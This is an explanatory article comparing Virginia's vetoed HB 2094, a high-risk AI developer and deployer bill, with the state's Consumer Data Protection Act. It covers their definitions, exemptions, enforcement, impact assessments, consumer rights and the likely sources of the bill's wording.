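# Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 and Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act

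## What were HB 2094 and the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act?

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a 2025 Virginia bill to regulate AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets an apartment or a loan. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado sponsored it, the General Assembly passed it by narrow margins, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act (VCDPA), enacted in 2021 and in force since January 1, 2023, already covered some of the same decisions. It regulates what companies may do with personal data, including some of the automated judgments they make about people. Whether the veto left a gap depends partly on how far the bill went beyond that law.

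Maldonado is a Democrat from Prince William County, an attorney and consultant who has worked in the technology industry. In Pluribus News' *Q&A*, an interview from around the start of the 2025 session, Maldonado described hiring software that had left "women or people of color stripped out" of the candidate lists reaching human resources staff. Maldonado wanted developers to test such systems before release, saying "you need to check before you make it public." A group's absence from a system's output would not by itself prove a fault, Maldonado said, but the developer would have to find out why. Maldonado answered the objection that anti-discrimination law already punishes such results with "both-and," meaning penalties afterwards and checks beforehand, and cited social media as a case where legislators had waited too long.

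### The privacy law of 2021

The VCDPA passed quickly and with little opposition. The House version was introduced on January 20, 2021, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Gray, Sanderson and Adams report in *Emerging Patchwork or Laboratories of Democracy?*, written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, that the House passed it 89 to 9 on January 29 and the Senate passed its own version 36 to 0 a week later. The Virginia General Assembly's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2021) lists March 2 as the approval date. Virginia became the second state, after California, with a privacy law that covers business in general instead of a single industry. Shively (2021), in *Silver Medal in Consumer Privacy Race Goes to … Virginia?*, attributed the speed to the bill's lack of a private right of action, meaning that people whose rights a company violated could not sue under it.

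In an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight, Shively traced much of the Consumer Data Protection Act's text to drafts of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill then before the Washington State legislature. Senator Dave Marsden, a lead sponsor, told Government Technology that the Virginia bill took "a little bit of California, a lot from the state of Washington," with simpler and shorter language. Gray and colleagues found the two bills similar in structure, but with differences. Virginia left out nonprofits, which the Washington draft covered, and it exempted whole companies covered by the federal health and financial privacy laws, while Washington exempted only their regulated data. Libin, Marmor and Reynolds (2021), in *Virginia Poised to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*, also saw European and Californian ideas in the bill but did not think it was a "copycat" of any of its sources.

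EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, gave a less flattering account of the drafting in a briefing against a similar Georgia bill, writing that Amazon originally drafted Virginia's law. The Record, a news site, repeated a milder claim from a report by EPIC and the US PIRG Education Fund, that Amazon wrote part of the law. Both claims trace back to EPIC, a critic of the law, so they don't independently support each other. They also don't contradict Marsden, since a company can give a legislator a text that follows another state's draft.

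The VCDPA places most of its duties on the controller, the person or company that determines why and how personal data are processed. Personal data means information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. The Code of Virginia's *Definitions* defines a consumer as a Virginia resident "acting only in an individual or household context." The act does not cover most small firms because, under the Code's *Scope; exemptions*, it applies to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or at least 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling personal data. It also exempts state agencies, nonprofits and universities, as well as data about job applicants and employees that a company uses in that context.

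Consumers can ask a covered controller whether it holds data about them and see that data. They can also have errors corrected, have the data deleted, and get a portable copy of what they supplied. They can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and what the Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers* calls "profiling in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects." Profiling is automated processing that evaluates, analyzes or predicts something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or behavior. The decisions are those in which a controller provides or denies things like housing, lending, insurance or health care. A controller has 45 days to answer a request, which it can extend once by another 45, and it must offer an appeal if it refuses.

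A controller also has duties that apply even when no one makes a request. The Code of Virginia's *Data controller responsibilities; transparency* limits collection to data reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose and requires reasonable security and a clear privacy notice. A controller needs consent before it processes sensitive data, such as data that reveals a person's race or a health diagnosis, and it may not process personal data in violation of state or federal anti-discrimination law. For certain uses, it must also carry out a data protection assessment, which documents how the benefits of the processing weigh against the risks to consumers. Profiling requires an assessment when it poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of harms such as unlawful disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group.

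Other states copied this version. Nineteen states enacted comprehensive privacy laws between 2018 and 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape* (2025). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026) describes many of the later ones as following Virginia's "more limited model" rather than California's. The report that The Record covered classified every state's law except California's as following Virginia's model.

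### What HB 2094 would have required

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) is the enrolled text of HB 2094, the final version that both chambers passed and sent to the governor. The bill defines a developer as a business that builds or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system and makes it available in Virginia, and a deployer as a business that uses such a system to make consequential decisions. For example, if a software company trains a model on past tenancies to score rental applicants, and a property manager rejects anyone who scores too low, the software company is a developer and the property manager is a deployer.

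HB 2094 defines a consequential decision as one with a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect" on whether a consumer gets any of nine things: housing, employment, education, lending, health care, insurance, legal services, marital status, or parole or other release from custody or court supervision. A high-risk AI system is a machine-learning system "specifically intended" to make such a decision on its own or be a substantial factor in making it.

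The phrase "substantial factor" considerably narrowed the bill. An output counted only if it could alter the outcome and served as the "principal basis" for the decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. The property manager who rejects low scorers automatically would plainly have been covered. One whose staff read each file, look at the score and sometimes overrule it would have had a strong argument that the act did not apply. The bill also excluded systems intended to perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and the vendor might have argued that its score did only that for somebody else's assessment. Other excluded technologies included calculators, spreadsheets, and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory content.

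HB 2094 addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race, disability, age or limited proficiency in English. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to discrimination that other laws forbid. The bill would have added precautions against it.

For the software company, these began with a reasonable duty of care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the uses it intended and contracted for. It could not have supplied the scoring system to the property manager without papers stating, among other things:

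- what the system is for, and its known limitations, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination;
- how the company evaluated its performance before sale;
- what the company did to reduce the risk of discrimination;
- how a person should use the system and monitor it.

The documents had to be detailed enough for the property manager to complete its own assessment. If the company later changed the model in a way that created a new material risk of discrimination, it had 90 days to update them. The company did not have to reveal trade secrets.

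The property manager would have owed a similar duty of care, with more requirements. Before using the score to turn anyone away, it would have needed a risk management policy and program that were reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also have needed an impact assessment, which is a documented review of the system's purpose, input data, outputs, performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk. The manager would have had to complete this review before first using the system and again before relying on a significant update. If developers and deployers met all their listed obligations, courts would have presumed that they had used reasonable care, unless that presumption was rebutted.

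By the time the system interacted with the applicant, the property manager had to tell her the system's purpose and nature and what decision was at stake. The manager also had to describe in plain language which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant, and had to send her the decision without undue delay.

If the manager turned her down, her rights under the bill would have depended on where the model's data came from. If the model had used an eviction record bought from a data broker, the manager would have had to give her the principal reasons for the refusal, including how far the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where that data came from. She would also have had a chance to correct inaccurate data, for which the bill referred to the VCDPA, and to appeal, with human review "if technically reasonable and practicable."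 If the model had used only what she wrote on the application form, she would have had none of these rights, even if her answers were truthful and the model was biased, because the bill reserved them for adverse decisions based on data beyond what the consumer had provided directly.

The bill largely did not apply to several industries whose decisions it classed as consequential. Banks and mortgage lenders could comply by following regulators' existing guidance on high-risk AI systems, and the bill exempted state-supervised insurers on similar grounds. Only the Attorney General would have been able to enforce it, as with the VCDPA.

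### Passage, veto and the Colorado model

HB 2094 was a second attempt. Maldonado had filed a predecessor, HB 747, in the 2024 session, and it did not become law. Maldonado then worked on the text with industry, civil society and labor groups, and the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science endorsed the idea in concept. The new bill was prefiled on January 7, 2025. Its margins, as Plural's *HB 2094* (2025) records them, were nothing like those of the privacy law:

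| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology committee reports the bill | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee reports it | 12–10 |
| February 4 | House passes it | 51–47 |
| February 19 | Senate passes it with a substitute text | 21–19 |
| February 20 | House agrees to the Senate text | 52–46 |
| March 24 | Governor vetoes it | – |
| April 2 | House sustains the veto | – |

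Committees rewrote the bill more than once, so the enrolled bill differs from the January version. Youngkin vetoed it partly on the ground that Virginia already had laws on discrimination and privacy. An override takes two thirds of the members present in each chamber, and the bill had never come close to that in either. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

*Victory in Virginia*, a supporter's account written while HB 2094 was awaiting the governor's signature, called the bill "modeled after the Colorado AI Act," the 2024 statute on high-risk AI systems. People who followed the bill at the time did not usually describe it as derived from Virginia's privacy law. Colorado never put its AI act into operation. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the act's repeal and replacement to May 14, 2026. The successor, SB 26-189, which Zweifel-Keegan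 (2026) calls narrower in *A view from DC*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Colorado label makes it unclear how much HB 2094 drew on the VCDPA. Wording that the two Virginia texts share could have come directly from the state's own code, through Colorado, which has its own privacy law, or from definitions that legislators in many states now reuse. Virginia and Colorado may also have influenced each other. Pluribus News counted Maldonado among the first lawmakers to file a comprehensive bill of this kind and described the 2024 bill as a model for other states. Maldonado also sat on the steering committee of a multistate working group where legislators exchanged ideas on AI policy.

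In the interview, Maldonado cited the privacy law as a precedent for Virginia leading on technology, not as a source for HB 2094's language. But Maldonado did propose changes to the law's text in another bill, which was prefiled the same day as HB 2094 and is reproduced in LegiPlex's *Virginia House Bill HB2250* (2025). That bill would have amended the VCDPA's sections on definitions, consumer rights, controller duties and enforcement, and created a separate act on transparency about AI training data. HB 2094 left those sections unchanged and proposed a new chapter alongside them.

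## What did HB 2094 share with the privacy law?

HB 2094 repeats some of the VCDPA's wording, most closely in its definition of a consumer. The definition in the Virginia General Assembly's enrolled bill differs by only a few words from the one in the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions*. Both texts protect "a natural person who is a resident of the Commonwealth" and who acts only in an individual or household context, and both exclude "a natural person acting in a commercial or employment context." That exclusion was an awkward fit for HB 2094, which also covered access to employment.

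### The decisions on each list

The two lists of important decisions share seven subjects: housing, insurance, lending, education, employment, health care and criminal justice. HB 2094 adds marital status and legal services. It omits the VCDPA's "access to basic necessities, such as food and water," so a grocery service that automatically refused a customer could come under the privacy law's list but not the bill's. It also narrows "criminal justice" to parole, probation, pardons and other release from custody or court supervision. That change has limited practical effect because neither text applies to the state bodies that make most of these decisions, and only private contractors could have come under either version.

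The lists also work differently. In the VCDPA, "legal or similarly significant effects" is part of a defined term that covers any decision resulting in the provision or denial of something on the list, without proof that the effect was serious. HB 2094 made a similar phrase a test that each decision had to meet.

The VCDPA's definition also requires that the same company make the decision and provide or deny the service. Suppose a landlord lets a screening firm's software decide which applicants to accept. The firm has no housing to provide, so its decision would probably not meet the definition. HB 2094 had no such condition, so the firm could have been a deployer.

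Neither list clearly covers approvals on worse terms. If the property manager's software accepts an applicant but doubles her deposit, it has not denied her an apartment. The January version of HB 2094 also covered "the cost or terms" of each item, but legislators later removed those words. The deletion brought the bill closer to the VCDPA, though legislators may simply have wanted a narrower bill.

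### Exemptions

Subsections A to E of the bill's exemptions closely follow the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-582. Limitations*. Both texts begin by listing what the law does not stop a business from doing, such as answering a subpoena, cooperating with the police, protecting someone's life, responding to fraud or conducting approved research. Some items match word for word, including "investigate, establish, exercise, prepare for, or defend legal claims." Subsection B of each text then lists the same four activities in the same order: internal research, product recalls, repair of technical errors, and internal operations that the consumer would reasonably expect. Both protect evidentiary privilege and free speech, and both require a business to prove that it qualifies for an exemption.

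The exemptions in the two texts differ in minor ways. HB 2094 adds exemptions for public health measures, action against child sexual abuse material, and trade secrets. It omits the VCDPA's protection for a company that lawfully passes data to another company without knowing that the recipient intends to break the law. It also omits the VCDPA's rule that processing under an exemption must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the exempt purpose.

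Some of the shared wording could have had a much larger effect in the AI bill. The VCDPA does not restrict a company's ability to provide a product that a consumer specifically requests, or to take steps at her request before entering a contract. In a privacy law this exemption is modest, since a shop needs a customer's address to deliver an order. HB 2094 contains the same exemption, but rental applications, loan applications and requests for insurance all begin with a consumer asking for something. The property manager could have argued that scoring an applicant was just a step taken at her request before a lease. The exemption itself does not rule out that argument, but accepting it would have removed most of the bill's effect, and a court would have had good reason to reject it because HB 2094 calls for exemptions to be "construed narrowly."

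Subsection B has a similar problem. The VCDPA protects a company's ability to "collect, use, or retain data" for the four listed activities. HB 2094 drops that phrase and protects the activities themselves, so its exemption for expected internal operations has no obvious limit.

### Developers, deployers, controllers and processors

The roles are only loosely alike, since the VCDPA sorts companies by their relation to personal data and HB 2094 sorts them by their relation to an AI system. Besides the controller, the VCDPA defines a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

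A deployer will often also be a controller. The property manager, who collects the applications and decides to score them, is both. The software company's role under the VCDPA depends on how it handles data. If it runs the scoring on its own servers for the manager, it is a processor. If it sells a program that the manager runs in-house, it may never handle an applicant's data, in which case it has no role under the VCDPA with respect to her, although it is still a developer under HB 2094. If it trained the model on tenancy records it gathered for its own purposes, it is the controller of those records.

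HB 2094 had no counterpart to the size thresholds in the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-576. Scope; exemptions*. It applied to "any person doing business in the Commonwealth" who met the definition of a developer or deployer, so a property manager with 300 tenants could have been a deployer despite being far too small for the VCDPA to cover. The bill also had no general exemption for nonprofits or private universities, both of which are fully exempt from the privacy law.

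### Enforcement

The enforcement rules in the two texts are similar in outline but differ in most details. The VCDPA's are in the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-584. Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses* (2021) and *§ 59.1-583. Investigative authority* (2021), while HB 2094 puts all of its rules in one section.

| | VCDPA | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
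| Private right of action | None | None |
| Grounds for a civil investigative demand | Reasonable cause to believe that a violation has happened, is happening or is about to happen | Reasonable cause to believe that a violation has happened or is happening |
| Cure period | 30 days, mandatory | 45 days, discretionary |
| Defense for violations that a business finds and cures itself | None | Yes, with conditions |
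| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $7,500 | Up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if willful |
| Where the penalties go | A state fund for regulation, consumer advocacy and enforcement | The Literary Fund, which supports public schools |

Under the VCDPA, the Attorney General must give a company 30 days' written notice naming the provisions at issue. If the company fixes the problem in that time and states in writing that it has done so and will commit no further violations, the Attorney General cannot sue. Under HB 2094, the Attorney General had to consult the business and determine whether a cure was possible. If it was, the Attorney General could offer 45 days but did not have to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* also described this cure period as discretionary. The bill listed factors for this decision, including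 the number of violations, the size of the business, the likelihood of injury to the public and whether the cause was a human or technical error.

HB 2094 also gave businesses an affirmative defense, which the accused business has to establish. It applied if a business discovered its own violation, cured it within 45 days of discovering it, notified the Attorney General with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the act. The January version required the business to discover the violation through red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, but the enrolled bill accepted any method of discovery.

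A business that committed 100 violations and cured none of them could owe up to 100 × $7,500 = $750,000 under the VCDPA. Under HB 2094, it would have owed up to 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 if none were willful, and between $100,000 and $1 million if all were. The bill's maximum was therefore less than a seventh of the privacy law's for non-willful violations and a third higher for willful ones. Unlike the VCDPA, the bill also set a minimum for willful violations. These totals exclude legal costs, which the Attorney General could seek under either text.

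The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. HB 2094 treats each violation as separate, but that does not settle what counts as a single violation. If the property manager skipped one impact assessment and then screened 100 applicants, a court might have found 100 violations, or only one with a maximum penalty of $1,000.

### Where the matching text came from

Apart from the VCDPA itself, the obvious candidate for a source of HB 2094 is Colorado's AI act. MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems*, an industry tracker's account of the 2025 session, lists HB 2094 among bills based on that act and on Connecticut's SB 2. The relevant version of the act is the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (SB 24-205, 2024), as it stood before Colorado replaced it.

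On January 9, 2024, Maldonado prefiled an earlier bill, HB 747, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the introduction of Colorado's bill to April 10, three months later. Any wording in HB 2094 that was already in HB 747 therefore cannot have come from the Colorado bill as filed, although legislators in both states may have used an older common draft.

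| Feature | VCDPA (2021) | HB 747 (January 2024) | Colorado act (May 2024) | HB 2094 (enrolled, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer" limited to an individual or household context | Yes | No definition | No | Yes |
| Exemption for providing what a consumer requests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exemption for internal operations the consumer expects | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Algorithmic discrimination defined with a list of protected traits | No | No | Yes | Yes |
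| List of excluded technologies, such as calculators and spreadsheets | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties of $1,000, or up to $10,000 if willful | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The definition of "consumer" is the strongest evidence that HB 2094 borrowed directly from the privacy law. HB 747 as filed did not define the term, but by January 2025 HB 2094 had a definition almost identical to the privacy law's, which is in the same title of Virginia's code. The wording cannot have come from Colorado's AI act, which defines a consumer as "an individual who is a Colorado resident." The drafters could have taken it from another law that repeats the privacy law's language, but the simplest explanation is that they took it from the privacy law itself.

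Most of the exemptions did not come from Colorado's act either. That act has no exemption for providing a requested product, performing a contract with a consumer or expected internal operations. The VCDPA, HB 747 and HB 2094 have all three. But the exemptions in the bills may not have come directly from the VCDPA. The VCDPA puts requested products, contracts and steps before a contract into one item, while both of Maldonado's bills list them as three. The VCDPA refers to "local laws, rules, or regulations" where the bills have "municipal ordinances or regulations," and its limitations section has no public health item. These small changes could be the work of Virginia drafters, or they could have come from another state's edited copy of the VCDPA.

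Connecticut may be that intermediate source, because its privacy legislation resembles HB 2094 at a point where the VCDPA does not. The Connecticut General Statutes' *§ 42-529e. Enforcement by Attorney General* gives the Attorney General discretion over whether to allow a cure. It lists the same six factors as HB 2094, in the same order and with slightly different wording, and then adds the sensitivity of the data. Another Connecticut provision, reproduced by FindLaw, introduced the same kind of discretion for controllers and processors on January 1, 2025. The VCDPA has no such list. Maldonado tried to add one through HB 2250, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (2025), which would have changed "shall" to "may" in the VCDPA's cure provision and told the Attorney General to weigh seven factors, most of them the same as HB 2094's. Here Maldonado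 was proposing similar new rules for both texts, not basing the AI bill on the existing privacy law.

The penalties have a clear Virginia precedent outside the VCDPA. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-601. Enforcement; civil penalty* (2023) belongs to a chapter on genetic data privacy. Its five subsections cover the Attorney General's exclusive authority, civil investigative demands, injunctions, penalties and how violations are counted. HB 747 repeats all five in the same order with almost no changes. It keeps the dollar amounts, the payment into the Literary Fund and a sentence saying that the Attorney General need not prove damages. HB 2094 starts from the same text but changes more of it. The January version no longer allowed investigative demands over a violation that was "about to" happen, and the enrolled bill also dropped the sentence on damages.

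That sequence makes the genetic data chapter, or a template behind it, a much more likely source of the penalty clause than the VCDPA. Colorado's act is an unlikely source because it treats a violation as an unfair trade practice, with a maximum penalty of $20,000 according to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm that compared the two AI measures. The provisions on exclusive authority and investigative demands have no single identifiable source. Virginia's privacy law, its genetic data chapter and both of Maldonado's bills all use nearly the same sentences, down to a cross-reference to § 59.1-9.10 of the code, so the wording looks like standard Virginia drafting.

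HB 2094 and the VCDPA both bar private lawsuits, but a shared rule can be misleading evidence of borrowing. The VCDPA cannot provide "the basis for, or be subject to, a private right of action," and Colorado's AI act uses nearly the same wording. HB 2094 instead states that it does not create "a private cause of action in favor of any person aggrieved."

Other parts of HB 2094 do appear to come from Colorado's AI law. HB 747 defined algorithmic discrimination in one short sentence, while HB 2094 has Colorado's much longer definition, with nearly the same protected traits and the same exception for private clubs. Its list of excluded technologies follows Colorado's order but adds autonomous vehicles. Colorado excluded these technologies only if they did not make, or serve as a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, but HB 2094 removed that condition.

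Language that was missing from HB 747 in January 2024 and present in HB 2094 a year later did not necessarily come from Colorado. JCOTS, the legislature's technology commission, had endorsed HB 747 "in concept," a category for drafts that were still changing. A House committee proposed a substitute text on February 5, 2024, according to the Virginia General Assembly's record, two months before Colorado's bill appeared. Connecticut's SB 2 also remains a possible source for both states.

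The list of consequential decisions is the hardest part to trace. HB 747, Maldonado's earlier bill, already had the phrase "material legal, or similarly significant, effect," with the same commas as HB 2094, and it included criminal justice, which is on the VCDPA's list but not Colorado's. However, "education enrollment or an education opportunity" and "a legal service" are in Colorado's AI act and not in HB 747. HB 2094 therefore seems to combine HB 747's list with Colorado's. Colorado's AI act also refers to the right under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects," the phrase that Virginia's privacy law uses. By 2024 both states' privacy laws used those words, so their presence in HB 2094 does not show which law the drafters used.

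## Where did the two laws' duties overlap?

HB 2094 and the VCDPA overlapped most where a large private company let software make an important decision about a consumer with little human involvement. The VCDPA requires such a company to let consumers opt out of the profiling, and to assess it if harm is foreseeable. HB 2094 would have required a different assessment and given consumers rights that mostly began after a company turned them down. It would also have covered smaller companies, but not decisions in which a person seriously considered the software's output.

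### The VCDPA's two profiling rules

A consumer can opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" a controller's decision to provide or deny something on the statutory list, such as housing. The definition of profiling in the Code of Virginia begins with "any form of automated processing." Neither phrase requires the software to decide alone, so the right also covers a score that a human reads before deciding.

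The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide Virginia*, describes the right more narrowly, as covering "solely automated decisions." Neither Virginia's definition of profiling nor its opt-out provision contains the word "solely." *Automated Decisionmaking and Profiling (ADM) Requirements in U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2024), a survey by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within a law firm, lists Florida, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas as states that confine profiling to solely automated processing. It puts Virginia in the majority that do not, which makes Baker Donelson's reading hard to defend.

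The opt-out is difficult to use, mainly because a consumer may not know that anyone is profiling her. The Code of Virginia requires a controller to disclose data sales and targeted advertising conspicuously, and how to opt out of them, but has no such rule for profiling. A landlord's privacy notice must state why the landlord processes personal data and how consumers can exercise their rights, but the landlord does not have to tell an applicant when she applies that software will score her. She must also send a separate request to each company. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership found that, as of May 2024, no state required companies to honor a universal browser signal for opting out of profiling, though some states require this for advertising. A company has 45 days to respond to a request, and someone else may have rented the apartment by then.

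The VCDPA also does not entitle her to have a human make the decision instead. A controller may not penalize consumers for exercising their rights, but the same provision lets it offer a different price, quality or selection to someone who has opted out. For children under 13, this kind of profiling is opt-in. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Summary* lists it among the activities that need verifiable parental consent.

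The assessment rule depends on risk instead of on the decision. The Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments* requires one when profiling presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of:

- unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, or unlawful disparate impact on them;
- financial, physical or reputational injury;
- an intrusion into private affairs that a reasonable person would find offensive;
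- other substantial injury.

"Unlawful disparate impact" is the VCDPA's closest equivalent to HB 2094's "algorithmic discrimination." The other risks have little to do with discrimination, and none of them requires a decision about housing, loans or anything else on the list. A retailer that predicts which customers are pregnant could need an assessment even if it never refuses a customer anything.

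### The two assessments

| | VCDPA data protection assessment | HB 2094 impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profiling with a foreseeable risk of a listed harm; also data sales, targeted advertising, sensitive data and other high-risk processing | Use of a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision |
| Timing | Not stated | Before first use, and before relying on a significant update |
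| Contents | Benefits weighed against risks to consumers, taking safeguards into account | Eight listed items |
| Record keeping | No stated period | While the system is in use and for at least three years afterwards |
| Attorney General's access | By civil investigative demand, if relevant to an investigation | If relevant to an investigation, with trade secrets withheld |

The VCDPA's profiling trigger for a data protection assessment applies only if the profiling presents a foreseeable risk, so a controller has to judge that risk first. Under HB 2094, a deployer would have needed an impact assessment even for a system it had good reason to think was fair.

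Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law* interprets the VCDPA as requiring an assessment before processing starts. That makes sense, since weighing the risks afterwards would protect nobody in the meantime, but on timing the provision itself states only that it covers processing activities created or generated after January 1, 2023. It also does not expressly require assessments to be updated.

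HB 2094 required a new assessment before a "significant update" but didn't define the term. The House substitute of January 27, 2025 had defined it as an update that significantly changed a system's use or key functionality and created a new or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Without that definition, it is unclear whether retraining a tenant-scoring model on another year of data would have counted.

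The eight items in the Virginia General Assembly's enrolled bill were, in short:

1. the system's purpose, context and benefits, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it;
2. for later assessments, whether the uses still matched what the developer intended;
3. the kinds of data going in and the outputs coming out;
4. the kinds of data the deployer used to customize the system, if it did;
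5. the metrics for performance and known limitations;
6. what the deployer did to be transparent, including whether it told consumers about the system;
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment;
8. an analysis of the system's validity and reliability, again with metrics.

The last item had no equivalent in the VCDPA. A tenant score, for example, would be valid if it predicted something relevant, such as missed rent, and reliable if it did so consistently. In *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the assessment more demanding than the one in Colorado's AI act because it included this analysis of validity and reliability, but less frequent because Colorado required an assessment every year.

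HB 2094 did not require deployers to weigh benefits against risks. A landlord could have completed all eight items and recorded a serious risk of discrimination without writing down whether the benefits justified it. Any limit on that landlord would have had to come from the bill's separate duty of care. The VCDPA does require weighing, but a controller can conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks without testing its score. HB 2094 did not expressly require a comparison of results between protected groups either. The January substitute would have required deployers to keep the raw data from "disparate impact testing," but the enrolled bill replaced those words with a reference to performance and known limitations.

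Neither law made companies publish their assessments or send them to the state unprompted. The January substitute for HB 2094 would have required deployers to show consumers the results of their latest assessment, but legislators dropped that requirement. Both laws exempted from public records requests any assessments the Attorney General obtained. HB 2094 also let companies withhold trade secrets from the Attorney General. EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a letter written with the Consumer Federation of America, objected that this kept information from the only official who could enforce the act.

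### Would a VCDPA assessment have satisfied HB 2094?

A data protection assessment done for the VCDPA would have met HB 2094's impact assessment requirement only if it went well beyond the VCDPA's minimum. The law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that both laws let one assessment cover several comparable activities or systems. HB 2094 also treated an impact assessment made for another law as sufficient if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect," and the VCDPA has a nearly identical clause.

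The different names would probably not have mattered, since HB 2094 did not define "impact assessment," but the different contents would have. A short memo that weighed faster leasing against the risk of unfair refusals could meet the VCDPA's requirements without including performance metrics, an analysis of validity or a plan for monitoring, so it is hard to see how it would be similar in scope to the eight items.

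A company could still have written one document for both laws. The document would have needed HB 2094's eight items, the VCDPA's weighing of benefits and risks, and some attention to harms that HB 2094 left out, such as damage to a person's reputation. An assessment written only for HB 2094 would have lacked the last two, so it would not automatically have satisfied the VCDPA. The company would also have had to revisit the document before relying on a significant update, even if the VCDPA did not require a new assessment.

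HB 2094 presumed that a system met the "related requirements" on impact assessments if it conformed to a recognized standard, such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework. The VCDPA's assessment section has no such presumption.

### Rights before and after a decision

The VCDPA lets a consumer opt out before a company makes a decision. HB 2094 had no opt-out, but it required companies to notify consumers beforehand and, after some refusals, to give reasons and a chance to correct information and appeal.

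Notice under HB 2094 could have made the VCDPA's opt-out more useful, since an applicant who learned of a scoring system could have asked a covered company not to profile her. But the bill required notice by the time a deployer used the system "to interact with a consumer." A landlord whose tool scored applications in the background could have argued that the tool never interacted with applicants and that it therefore owed them no notice.

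HB 2094 offered reasons, correction and appeal only after adverse decisions that relied on personal data the consumer had not supplied directly. The January substitute had granted all three after any adverse decision. Greenberg Traurig described the final condition as a higher threshold than Colorado's.

HB 2094 never defined "personal data," so it was also unclear whether the condition covered public records. The VCDPA's definition excludes publicly available information, including lawfully available government records. If a court had borrowed that definition, a landlord could have rejected an applicant over a public eviction judgment without having to offer her reasons, a chance to correct the data, or an appeal, even though she never supplied the judgment. The ordinary meaning of "personal data" would include the judgment, and a court would have had grounds to prefer that meaning because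 the bill called for consumer rights to be read broadly.

A deployer could also refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer." EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America wanted this exception removed because it let the company judge what was best for the consumer. The bill gave the example of a delay that might endanger someone's life or safety. That would rarely apply to a rental application, but the wording did not limit the exception to dangerous delays.

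The VCDPA uses "appeal" differently, to mean a consumer's challenge to a controller's refusal of a request about her data, such as a request to opt out. The controller must answer the appeal in writing within 60 days and, if it still refuses, tell her how to complain to the Attorney General. The appeal does not reopen a decision to deny her an apartment. She can also request the personal data the landlord holds about her, which may well include her score, but the landlord need not explain why the score led to the denial.

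### The correction clause

HB 2094 referred to the VCDPA by name only once, in its rule on correcting data after an adverse decision. The deployer had to provide an opportunity to correct inaccuracies "pursuant to the provisions of the Consumer Data Protection Act." This clause is clear enough when the VCDPA covers the deployer, but it could be read in two quite different ways when the VCDPA does not.

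Shook, Hardy & Bacon read HB 2094's correction requirement as applying only in situations the VCDPA already covers. Under that reading, a landlord too small to be covered by the VCDPA would have owed a rejected applicant reasons and an appeal but no chance to correct her data. The other reading is that every deployer would have had to offer correction, and the VCDPA only supplied the procedure, such as how to verify the person's identity and how long the company has to respond. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* that correction would be "in accordance with" the VCDPA, which fits either reading.

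The drafting history gives weak support to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's interpretation. The January substitute cited the paragraph of the VCDPA that creates the right to correct data, while the enrolled bill cited the whole act, which could bring in its size thresholds and exemptions. However, the change may have been only stylistic.

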